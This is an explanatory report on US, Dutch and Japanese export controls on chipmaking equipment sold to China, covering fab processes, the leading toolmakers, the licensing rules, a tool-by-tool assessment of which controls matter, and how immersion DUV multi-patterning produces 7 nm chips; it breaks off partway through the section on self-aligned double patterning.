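# Export controls on allied chipmaking equipment: deposition, inspection and deep ultraviolet lithography tools in Chinese chip production

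## How chips are made, who makes the machines and how export controls work

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) is the machinery used to make computer chips. People in the industry call the machines tools and a chip factory a fab. Chinese fabs buy most of their tools from five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In 2024 they spent $38 billion with those companies, 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

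Since 2018 the United States has restricted part of this trade, and the Netherlands and Japan have followed with narrower rules. The main aim is to keep China from making advanced chips in large numbers. China still makes some, largely on imported machines. Much of the debate is about tools used to make both ordinary and advanced chips.

### One layer of a chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc that a supplier slices from a bar of nearly pure silicon. Most fabs use wafers 300 mm across, and makers of advanced chips use only that size. One wafer may carry a few dozen large chips or several thousand small ones, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer from the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

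To make a layer of narrow trenches in an insulating film, for example, a chipmaker first uses a deposition machine to lay the film over the whole wafer. In the most demanding steps, the machine does this one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine, the track, coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. The lithography machine, or scanner, then shines ultraviolet light through a plate bearing the pattern (the mask, or reticle) and shrinks the image onto the resist. It shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until copies fill the surface. With the most common type of resist, the areas exposed to light become soluble, and a developing chemical washes them away.

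The remaining resist works as a stencil. An etching machine cuts into the film through the openings, using gases or a chemical bath. On a different layer, the fab may instead fire charged atoms through the openings to change how the silicon conducts, a step called ion implantation. Etching, implantation, heat treatment (annealing) and polishing are together called modification because they alter or remove existing material. The fab then strips the leftover resist and cleans the wafer. Inspection and metrology machines look for defects, measure the trenches and check the overlay, which is how precisely one printed layer lines up with another. The fab then deposits the next film.

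A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and making one takes hundreds of steps over as long as four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Small losses at each step add up. If each of 500 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 61% would survive. Reducing the loss to one in ten thousand per step would raise that to about 95%. Real defects are less evenly spread, but these cumulative losses are why fabs inspect wafers throughout production. A fab that checked only finished chips could lose months of output to one badly adjusted machine.

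Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips that Chinese fabs make with older scanners at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At those rates, a wafer with room for 60 large chips produces 24 working ones instead of 48, so the fab needs twice as many wafers and roughly twice the machine time for the same output.

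Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, use 193 nm light and a film of water under the lens. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print much finer patterns. Leading fabs use EUV for their finest layers and DUV for the rest. The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, so Chinese fabs print their finest layers in several DUV passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

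### Kinds of chip, and which ones count as advanced

Logic chips perform calculations. They include the processors in phones and computers and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. DRAM is the fast working memory that these processors use, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. AI chips need a lot of DRAM, usually as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM. NAND is the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells.

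A node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, is a label for a generation of manufacturing process. A smaller number means more transistors in the same space and less power for the same work, but no part of a 7 nm chip has to measure 7 nm. Under US rules, logic chips count as advanced at 16/14 nm and below. NAND memory counts as advanced at 128 layers or more, and DRAM at about 18 nm or below, or above a set density of memory cells.

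The logic threshold of 16/14 nm is around the point where chipmakers moved from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones, called FinFETs, which GPUs depend on. The logic and memory thresholds cover very different shares of China's industry. Most logic production worldwide still uses processes older than 16/14 nm, because older logic chips keep selling for decades, while memory fabs upgrade continually. The House Select Committee on the CCP therefore concluded that the memory thresholds cover most of the memory that China makes.

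### The toolmakers

*Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank IAPS, put the cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, and equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of that. Individual machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. Five companies supply most of the machines.

| Company | Home | What it sells | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Tools for most steps, except lithography and resist coating | Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron |
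| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Applied |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology | Applied, Tokyo Electron |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, including all EUV machines | Nikon, Canon |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied, Lam, KLA |

The usual estimate of the five firms' joint share is 80 to 85% of the world market. The committee reached it by dividing their $97.5 billion of revenue in 2024 by worldwide equipment sales of $117.1 billion, which gives 83%. The figure is rough because the revenue appears to include servicing as well as new machines, and the companies' financial years don't coincide.

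The market for chipmaking equipment is more concentrated at some steps than others, which affects what any one government can do alone. In lithography, ASML holds about 83% of the market. Its two competitors, the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, sell mostly for older nodes, though Nikon also makes immersion DUV scanners. No American company sells such scanners, so Washington can't cut China off from them by restricting only its own firms. In etching and deposition, American and Japanese companies sell competing machines, so if Washington bans sales of the American ones, Chinese customers buy from Tokyo Electron instead.

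Chinese companies are further behind in chipmaking tools than in most industries. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a node that dates from 2004 (McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*). But Chinese toolmakers' sales are growing quickly. By the broker Bernstein's estimate, which the Hindustan Times reported, they held less than 10% of their home market in 2021 and hold more than 25% of it in 2026.

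### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports don't need a licence. When the rules require one, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping, and officials judge the application under a stated review policy. The policy may be case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them to approve it.

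Export controls apply either to a type of machine or to particular buyers. A country-wide control covers a type of tool, defined by its technical description, and requires a licence to export it to any customer in a given country. US country-wide controls on China cover over three dozen types of tool, which fabs need only for advanced chips.

An end-user control applies to particular firms or factories. The main one is the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add an organisation to the list if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation acts against US national security or foreign policy or may come to do so. Sellers then need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the listed organisation is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary. BIS says its most common policy for reviewing these licence applications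 is a presumption of denial.

A listing doesn't always amount to a ban, because the licensing policy varies by entry. When the U.S. Department of Commerce listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, it applied the presumption of denial only to items needed uniquely to make chips at 10 nm and below. BIS later licensed other sales to the company.

Two other US lists have milder effects. One bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese military-industrial firms, and the other names companies that the Defense Department links to the Chinese armed forces. Selling a machine to a Chinese chipmaker on any of the three lists isn't necessarily illegal, though such firms are often called "restricted". For the two milder lists, the seller may not need a licence.

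An end-use control also requires sellers to get a licence to supply any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, whether or not the factory is on a list. This rule matters most for CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, which was still not on the Entity List in November 2025.

All of this presupposes that US law applies to the machine in the first place. For foreign-made goods the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends its jurisdiction to products that depend on American technology. For chipmaking tools the chain of reasoning runs as follows:

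1. American tools, or foreign tools built on American technology, stand in practically every fab in the world.
2. Any chip from such a fab is therefore a product of US technology.
3. Any machine with such a chip inside it falls within US reach, wherever its maker assembled it.

In its 2024 rule on chipmaking tools, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat a single integrated circuit in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. McGuire considers the rule nearly impossible to design around, since a toolmaker would have to remove American technology from its whole supply chain.

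The rule restricts a tool under US jurisdiction only if the tool also fits one of the rule's technical descriptions and is going to a controlled destination or to one of the listed firms that BIS has marked for this purpose. Exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, are exempt. BIS justified the exemption by saying that those governments have the power to control the key tools themselves. ASML and Tokyo Electron are therefore subject mainly to Dutch and Japanese law when they ship from home, though some US controls cover tools from plants in countries without an exemption, such as Malaysia, even when a Dutch or Japanese group owns the plant.

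### The same machine, two buyers

An American-made etching machine that works as well for 28 nm chips as for 7 nm chips is node-agnostic, and no country-wide control covers it. A Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips and is on no list can buy it without a licence. If a fab on the Entity List orders the same machine, the seller has to apply to BIS, and the outcome depends on the review policy in that fab's entry. The policy is usually a presumption of denial, so the seller can expect a refusal. SMIC's 2020 entry was milder because its presumption of denial did not cover machines that 28 nm production also needs, so BIS could more readily license the sale. If the seller knows that the unlisted fab makes 7 nm chips, the end-use control applies and the seller needs a licence. For the types of machine that only advanced production requires, sales to either fab need a licence from the start.

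If Tokyo Electron offered the listed fab a comparable etcher from Japan, the US rule would exempt the shipment and only Japanese law would govern the sale. Japan restricts sales of certain tools to certain Chinese fabs but has no general ban on supplying those fabs, so the sale may well be legal.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms. BIS has since suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, an unlisted, legally separate subsidiary isn't bound by its parent's listing, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Moving the etcher from an unlisted fab to a listed one would itself require a licence, but US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit the fabs and check.

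These answers are current as of 5 December 2026 but may soon be out of date. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is meant to bring allied equipment controls up to the US level. Congress has not yet passed the combined bill.

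### Why Washington restricts the machines, and how Beijing answers

BIS gives military reasons first. It argues that advanced chips power AI systems that could speed up weapons design, guide autonomous weapons and support mass surveillance, and that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to pass civilian advances on to the armed forces. McGuire points out that a ban on selling AI chips to China works only while China can't make its own, so the machines matter more than any single shipment of chips. US officials also allege direct military links. In 2020 the Commerce Department cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military-industrial entities, though its announcement didn't include that evidence. The House committee tied both SMIC and the NAND maker YMTC to the People's Liberation Army, but did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

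Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the plan to put chip and equipment curbs into the defence bill. China can also retaliate economically, above all through its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. It suspended those restrictions in exchange for the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China's longer-term answer is to replace the foreign machines. Its main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, and a 2015 roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV scanners by 2025 and EUV by 2030. Whether the controls have sped this up is in dispute. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that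 they have "turbocharged" the effort to do without American tools. The House committee replies that the ambition is older than the controls, as the roadmap's date confirms. But Chinese fabs also had to be willing to buy Chinese machines, and a fab that fears losing its American supplier has a reason to try a local one that it lacked in 2015.

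## Deciding which deposition, modification and inspection tools matter

Some foreign machines are much easier for a Chinese fab to replace than others. A fab that can't get American polishing machines can buy Chinese ones, as several of China's biggest chipmakers already do. A fab that can't get American defect inspectors has far less to choose from. Governments therefore have to judge tools type by type, and four conditions decide most cases:

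1. Need: fabs can't make advanced chips at a tolerable cost without the tool.
2. Few suppliers: a handful of firms make it, all in countries willing to restrict it.
3. No substitute: no Chinese firm sells one that does the job well enough.
4. Separability: officials can describe the tool in a way that leaves out machines for older chips.

Restricting a tool achieves nothing if advanced chips don't need it, and little if the fab can buy it elsewhere. A tool can still be worth restricting if it lacks separability, meaning that factories also use it to make less advanced chips, such as those for cars and washing machines. Governments then have to choose between a country-wide control, which also affects those factories, and an end-user control, which buyers can try to evade.

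The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long weighed most of these points. In 2015 it dropped its control on anisotropic plasma etchers, which cut straight down into a film, because they could be supplied by countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control pact of some 40 states that doesn't include China. In 2023 it put etchers back on the list, but only atomically precise ones that come solely from member states (BIS, 2023).

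A control can also change the number of suppliers. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the niches that American firms dominate, because entering would have cost billions for a small market share. If only American firms left China, their rivals would have a large market to themselves and a reason to make that investment. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimate of decades already looks too long for ordinary etchers, though it may hold for the most advanced tools.

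### CSET's early map

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University mapped the chokepoints, tools with few suppliers and no good substitute, before most of today's controls existed. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, recorded that the US control list in October 2020 covered some deposition tools and high-current ion implanters, but no etching, polishing or inspection machines. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* then laid out three options for Washington: control lithography alone, control the other chokepoint tools, or control the full set. In 2021 CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* found that Chinese firms were weak in almost every type of equipment, and weakest in photolithography, metrology and inspection.

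The best evidence at the time that tools other than scanners matter came from Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2018. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still bringing its machines online. Applied Materials staff left the day Washington announced the ban, and engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. Khan suggests that ASML may have withdrawn its engineers because its scanners were of little use to a fab without deposition, etching and inspection tools. The plant halted operations in 2019, but it had lost all of those tools at once, so the case doesn't show which ones mattered most.

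### What the figures on Chinese toolmakers measure

Four Chinese firms come up repeatedly. Naura sells etching and deposition tools and furnaces. Engineers from Lam and Applied founded AMEC, which specialises in plasma etching. Piotech makes deposition tools and Hwatsing makes polishing machines. AMEC has the most detailed public record. It has developed 54 types of equipment, and by June 2026 it had installed more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One machine often holds several chambers, so AMEC has installed fewer machines than chambers.

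Chinese firms' share of tool sales inside China is much higher than their share worldwide. The market-research company Yole Group puts their 2025 home share at 23.2% (*China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*), while the China Semiconductor Industry Association puts it at 35% (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). The share varies by category. Chinese suppliers have over 30% of the home market in deposition, in etching and cleaning, and in polishing, but around 12% in ion implantation and in inspection and metrology, according to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*.

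These shares are weak evidence that a Chinese tool is good enough for advanced chips. They combine all nodes, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) found that Chinese firms sold tools almost exclusively for older nodes. TrendForce (2026) also reported that Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have to buy more than half of their equipment domestically, so some purchases reflect the quota more than the quality of the tool.

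The figures may also miss an important supplier. SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker in Shenzhen, has heavy backing from the telecoms and chip company Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. CSIS notes that Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries publish no financial data, and the sales data CSET uses exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself. If SiCarrier mainly equips Huawei's network of fabs, the market shares below barely reflect what it can supply.

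McGuire's estimate that an all-Chinese fab would reach only about 90 nm doesn't settle the question for these tools either, because it describes a whole production line, which is limited by its weakest machine. In China, that machine is the scanner. A Chinese etcher may be good enough for 28 nm work even though no Chinese scanner in volume production is.

### Deposition

Fabs put films on wafers in four main ways. In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they land on the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react at the surface and leave a solid behind. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits that reaction in two. The machine lets in one gas, which sticks to the surface until there is no room left. It then pumps out the excess and lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. Each cycle stops by itself after adding roughly a tenth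 of a nanometre. Epitaxy grows new crystal that continues the atomic pattern of the silicon underneath.

FinFETs make these jobs harder because the gate wraps around three sides of a thin upright fin. The gate's insulating film and the metals that set the transistor's switching voltage have to be equally thick on the top and sides of the fin. Methods that deposit material from above tend to leave too much on top. ALD coats every exposed surface evenly, so it suits the job, although it is slow and needs about 20 cycles to deposit a 2 nm film. The fab also grows silicon-germanium by epitaxy at either end of the fin. The atoms in that crystal are slightly further apart than in pure silicon, which squeezes the fin and lets current flow faster in some transistors. Stray oxygen or dirt spoils the crystal, so the tool has to keep the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert gas.

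Wiring also gets harder to make as chips shrink. Copper seeps into the surrounding insulator unless a barrier film lines the trench, and the barrier can't shrink as fast as the wire. A barrier 3 nm thick on each wall takes up 6% of the width of a 100 nm trench but 30% of a 20 nm trench, leaving 14 nm for the copper. This raises resistance, and BIS describes the contacts and lowest wiring layers as a bottleneck for the transistors they feed. Chipmakers respond with thinner barriers, with other metals such as cobalt and ruthenium, or with tungsten and molybdenum grown so that they need no barrier. The US list has entries for tools designed for each of these approaches. It also covers certain tools for carbon hard masks, which protect the wafer during etching when the resist is too thin to last.

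American firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, sold 61% of the world's deposition tools in 2024. Japanese firms had 15%, Dutch firms 11% and Chinese firms 7%, according to CSET, which analysed data from the research firm TechInsights. The leading Dutch supplier is ASM International, an ALD and epitaxy specialist that is separate from ASML. The average hides big differences:

- PVD: the United States had 86% and China just over 10%, nearly all of it Naura's.
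- CVD: the United States had 78% and China 7%. Piotech and Naura led, and AMEC entered the market in 2024.
- ALD: China had less than 1%, and gained nothing between 2019 and 2024.

ALD is therefore the deposition method that most clearly lacks a Chinese substitute. Yole lists advanced ALD and epitaxy among the technologies Chinese firms are working on, so the gap may now be narrower than the 2024 figures suggest. Those figures come partly from companies' own reports and partly from modelling, and CSET warns that market share lags behind what firms can make.

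### Etching

A plasma etcher fills a chamber with reactive gas and breaks the gas up with radio-frequency power. Charged fragments (ions) accelerate straight down onto the wafer, while neutral fragments (radicals) etch in every direction. By balancing the two, engineers can cut a vertical wall or etch sideways under a film. The etcher also has to remove one material and stop at the next. Engineers measure this by selectivity, the ratio of the two materials' etching speeds.

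Selectivity can matter a great deal in making the newest transistors, which have begun to replace FinFETs at the most advanced nodes. Their gate surrounds several stacked sheets of silicon, and the fab makes room for it by etching away the silicon-germanium layers between the sheets. If the etcher has to cut 50 nm sideways, it also removes 5 nm of silicon at a selectivity of 10 to 1, which is about the thickness of a sheet, but only half a nanometre at 100 to 1. The US control on wet-etching machines covers those with a selectivity of at least 100 to 1. It does little to limit Chinese 7 nm production, which uses FinFETs and doesn't need this step, but it would matter if a Chinese fab tried to make the newer transistors.

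FinFET logic and memory fabs use atomic layer etching, the counterpart of ALD, to remove material in very thin steps and leave clean vertical edges. In 3D NAND, fabs have to etch narrow holes through a tall stack of films, and each added layer makes the holes deeper. Memory makers therefore spend heavily on etching and deposition. YMTC and CXMT are both expanding, and Yole expects their orders to go largely to these tools and to polishing machines. In logic, multi-patterning also raises demand for etching and deposition tools because it adds steps for each fine layer.

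The market for dry (gas-based) etchers was worth about $18.5 billion in 2024. American firms held 59% and Japanese firms 29%. The main sellers were Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron. Chinese firms had 11%, up 9 percentage points in five years, while every other country lost share. Naura and AMEC each had about 5%.

It is harder to establish how advanced Chinese etchers are. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that Naura had begun mass production of 28 nm etching tools and that Chinese toolmakers were still working towards 14 nm. In the same month, *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (China Daily, 2026) said that AMEC's etchers were reportedly in use on 5 nm production lines. Both reports can be true, because a 5 nm line has many etching steps, some of them undemanding, and a machine that handles one of those doesn't replace the Lam machine at the hardest step. This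 matters for a control list because a ban on ordinary etchers would hurt a Chinese fab less each year, while a ban on the most precise ones would probably still leave it without an equal replacement.

### Implantation, annealing and polishing

An ion implanter turns a doping element such as boron or phosphorus into a beam of ions, filters out everything else with a magnet, and fires the beam into the silicon. The energy of the beam sets how deep the ions go, and its current and duration set how many land. Smaller transistors need shallower doping, which requires slower ions, but a slow beam spreads out because the ions repel each other. The main sellers are the American firms Applied Materials and Axcelis, with some Japanese competition. Yole estimates that Chinese makers have only 12% of their home market. Despite this concentrated supply, implanters are not a good chokepoint, because chips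 of every generation need doping and an implanter for 28 nm looks much like one for 7 nm.

Annealing uses heat to repair the crystal damage caused by implantation and to move the dopants into positions where they work. The heat also makes the dopants spread, over a distance that grows with the square root of the time. At a given temperature, a one-millisecond flash spreads them only about a thirtieth as far as a full second does. Advanced fabs therefore want very short, very hot treatments. BIS added annealing tools with specified parameters to its list in 2023. Chinese firms have done better with slower equipment. Their world share of tube furnaces for diffusion and deposition rose by 8 percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

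Chemical mechanical polishing presses the wafer against a rotating pad wet with abrasive slurry. A fab does this dozens of times per wafer, because a scanner can focus only on a very flat surface. American firms had 60% of this market in 2024, and Applied had most of that. Chinese firms' share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it Hwatsing's, and Yole finds that Chinese tools are replacing foreign ones fastest in polishing. Hwatsing says in its annual report that SMIC, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines. CSET considers polishers less complex than other fabrication tools, and a foreign ban on selling them to China would mostly send more orders to Hwatsing.

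Chinese-owned firms are even more established in dry stripping, which removes leftover resist with plasma. They supplied 35% of the world market in 2024, level with Japan. Most of that share belongs to Mattson, a US-based company that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. But the whole market was worth only about $300 million.

### Inspection and metrology

Optical inspection tools scan the wafer with light and compare each chip with its neighbours, since a real defect rarely appears in the same place on both. Defects quickly become harder to detect as they shrink. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, the amount of scattered light is proportional to the sixth power of the diameter, so a 10 nm particle scatters one sixty-fourth as much light as a 20 nm one, while the light from the surrounding pattern does not weaken.

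Electron beams can resolve much smaller features than light can, but they are slow. A 300 mm wafer has a surface of about 70,000 square millimetres. Imaging all of it in 10 nm pixels, at a billion pixels a second, would take about eight days. Fabs therefore scan large areas with light and use electron beams to sample small areas or re-examine suspicious spots.

Metrology tools measure the features a fab intends to make. Overlay tools compare marks in a new layer with marks in the one below, and the fab uses the result to correct the scanner. Electron microscopes measure the width of lines from above. Optical tools estimate the height and slope of a fin by matching its reflected light to a computer model. FinFETs need more measurement because more of their important dimensions are vertical or hidden. Multi-patterning also requires more measurement because several exposures have to line up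 to form one set of lines.

Global Market Insights, a market-research firm, estimates that KLA had over 49% of world sales of metrology and inspection tools in 2025, and that KLA, Applied Materials, ASML, Lasertec of Japan and Onto Innovation of the United States together had 78.8%. McGuire told Congress that a different group of five toolmakers, which doesn't include Lasertec or Onto, has 100% of the market. That can't be right for the whole category, since Lasertec and Onto also sell these tools and Yole puts Chinese suppliers' share of their home market at about 12%. It may be close to right for the most advanced tools, because Yole says Chinese fabs still depend on foreign vendors for high-end inspection, much as CSET found in 2021.

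### Why losing inspection tools lowers yield

A wafer can continue through production without an inspection, but not without an etching step, which is needed to pattern the chip. A fab denied new inspection tools can also keep using the ones it owns and test finished chips electrically. But it loses early warning of problems and much of the information engineers need to find out which of several hundred steps is causing them.

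In the simplest model of yield, fatal defects occur at random and the share of working chips is *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Under this model, a chip with the 40% yield reported for Chinese fabs has about four times as many fatal defects as the same chip with the usual 80% yield, though poor inspection is only one possible cause.

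In the same model, the yield of a chip with one-sixth of the area, made on the same two lines, would fall only from 96% to 86%. The defects that halve the output of big AI processors would have much less effect on small phone chips. So a control on inspection tools most affects the products that Washington cares about, even when the tool isn't specific to advanced chips.

A control on inspection tools also works gradually. A fab with a settled process and a full set of KLA machines would be little affected at first. A fab bringing up a new node would be affected much sooner, because engineers need the most measurements while they are still finding out what goes wrong.

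### The verdicts

The table applies the four conditions as of December 2026. "Yes" means the tool meets the condition, so tools that meet all four are the strongest candidates for a country-wide control. The entries on Chinese substitutes are judgements about advanced production and are the least certain in the table.

| Tool | Need | Few suppliers | No substitute | Separability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
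| ALD | Yes | Yes | Yes | For certain films | Ban advanced types country-wide |
| Epitaxy | Yes | Yes | Probably | For certain films | Ban advanced types country-wide |
| CVD and PVD | Yes | Yes | Only for the hardest films | Seldom | Country-wide for those films, otherwise by fab |
| Atomically precise etching | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Ban country-wide |
| Ordinary plasma etching | Yes | Yes | Less each year | No | Restrict by fab |
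| Ion implantation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Restrict by fab |
| Annealing | Yes | Yes | For the fastest types | For the fastest types | Split, as for CVD |
| Polishing | Yes | No longer | No | No | Weak candidate |
| Wafer inspection and metrology | For good yield | Yes | Mostly | Seldom | Restrict by fab, with a good case for going wider |
| Inspection of EUV masks | Only with EUV | Yes | Probably | Yes | Ban country-wide, for little effect now |

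The last row shows that the easiest tool to define isn't always the most useful one to ban. Inspection machines for EUV masks are easy to tell apart from those for older scanners' masks, because EUV masks reflect light and the others let it through. But Chinese fabs have no commercial EUV scanners that could use the masks.

### Why etching and deposition tools are hard to single out

A scanner's light source and lens limit what it can print, but an etching or deposition chamber has looser limits. It is a vacuum vessel with gas lines, a heater and a power supply, and what it makes depends largely on the recipe engineers run. The same chamber can fill a large contact on a 90 nm chip or, with different settings and better parts, a small one on a newer chip.

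BIS's first list of advanced tools, in October 2022, risked covering equipment used to make much older chips. One entry covered equipment "capable of" filling contacts with cobalt or tungsten without leaving voids wider than 3 nm. A commenter pointed out that fabs had been depositing tungsten by CVD at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. Another entry covered PVD tools that could put a thin layer of cobalt on copper wires, which 65 nm fabs had been doing for over ten years. BIS dropped the second entry. In the tungsten entry and similar ones, it replaced "capable of" with wording about what the equipment was designed to do. It also narrowed a control on ALD to cover tools designed to fill a whole interconnect but not those that only deposit a tungsten layer.

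The new wording exempts old machines, but it also lets more tools through. A toolmaker can design a machine to fall just short of a listed parameter, and a skilled customer may close some of the gap with its own recipes. The House committee makes this complaint about technical parameters throughout the country-wide controls. It proposes restricting all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, along with a list of node-agnostic chokepoint tools that BIS has already drawn up. That list includes etchers, implanters, and deposition, annealing and inspection tools. On 5 December 2026 it still applied only to certain Chinese fabs.

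The committee also objects to choosing tools one at a time. It argues that if governments ban only a few types, Chinese toolmakers can concentrate on copying those while other foreign machines keep the fabs running. The fabs then give the toolmakers the orders and engineering feedback they need to improve. A ban on everything would force China to replace every machine at once, with fewer working fabs to test the replacements in.

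The argument for export controls is strongest for inspection, implantation and atomic layer deposition tools, where Chinese firms sell little and a fab without foreign machines would struggle. It is weak for polishing and ordinary etching tools, because Chinese firms already have over 30% of the home market and a ban would give them most of the rest.

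## How immersion lithography makes 7 nm chips without EUV

### What one exposure can print

Unlike an etching chamber, a scanner has a hard limit on the detail it can print in one exposure. Engineers measure that detail by pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. Half the pitch, or half-pitch, is the width of each line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print is given by

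half-pitch = *k*<sub>1</sub> × *λ* / NA

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor *k*<sub>1</sub> covers everything else, including the resist, the shape of the light source and the corrections that engineers draw into the mask. They can lower it with effort, but ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25.

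The resolution limit comes from how a lens forms an image. A mask of fine lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, because their interference forms the lines on the wafer. Below the limit, the lens collects only one beam, and the wafer is lit evenly, with no lines.

The NA can't exceed 1 in air, and the best dry scanners reach 0.93. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, so a film of it under the lens raises the NA to 1.35.

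| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 | Half-pitch in production | Pitch in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 65 nm | 130 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38–40 nm | 76–80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 26 nm |

The production figures come from ASML's product pages *DUV lithography systems* (for a dry model) and *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* (for an immersion model), and from Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* (for EUV). Immersion scanners already work at a *k*<sub>1</sub> of about 0.27, so even a perfect process would only reduce the pitch from 76 nm to about 71 nm. To reach 76 nm, the scanner has to light the mask from just two opposite sides, which prints lines well in only one direction. Lines running in both directions need a pitch of about 80 nm. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), the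 industry's forecast at the time, also put the limit of a single exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm (an 80 nm pitch).

The finest wires on a 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 40 nm, and the fins of its transistors are even closer together. The smallest pitch a single immersion exposure can print is at least twice as large.

### Splitting a layer between exposures

In multi-patterning, the scanner never prints anything finer than its limit. The fab builds the fine pattern out of several coarse ones. The most direct method is to repeat lithography and etching on the same layer, which engineers call litho-etch-litho-etch. To make lines at a 40 nm pitch, a fab would:

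1. Deposit a hard mask on top of the layer.
2. Print every other line, at a pitch of 80 nm, and etch those lines into the hard mask.
3. Strip the resist, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps.
4. Etch those into the hard mask too, then etch the complete pattern into the layer below.

Splitting a pattern across several masks suits irregular patterns such as vias, the small vertical connections between wiring layers. Designers sort the vias onto different masks so that no two on the same mask are too close together. This is mathematically the same as colouring a map so that neighbours differ, with one colour per mask. According to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), manufacturers usually use two masks, and three or four when two aren't enough. The paper lists cost, time and alignment as the drawbacks.

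Alignment is a problem because the two exposures are independent. If the second lands 3 nm too far to the right, the 20 nm gaps between the lines become alternately 23 nm and 17 nm wide.

### Letting a film set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that error by doubling the lines without a second dense exposure. For the same 40 nm pitch, the fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at an 80 nm pitch and trims them to a width of 20 nm. A deposition tool then coats everything with a film 20 nm thick. An etcher cuts straight down, removing the film from the flat surfaces and leaving it only on the sides of the mandrels, as thin upright walls called spacers. The fab then removes the mandrels and uses the spacers, two per mandrel at a 40 nm pitch, as the stencil for the next etch.

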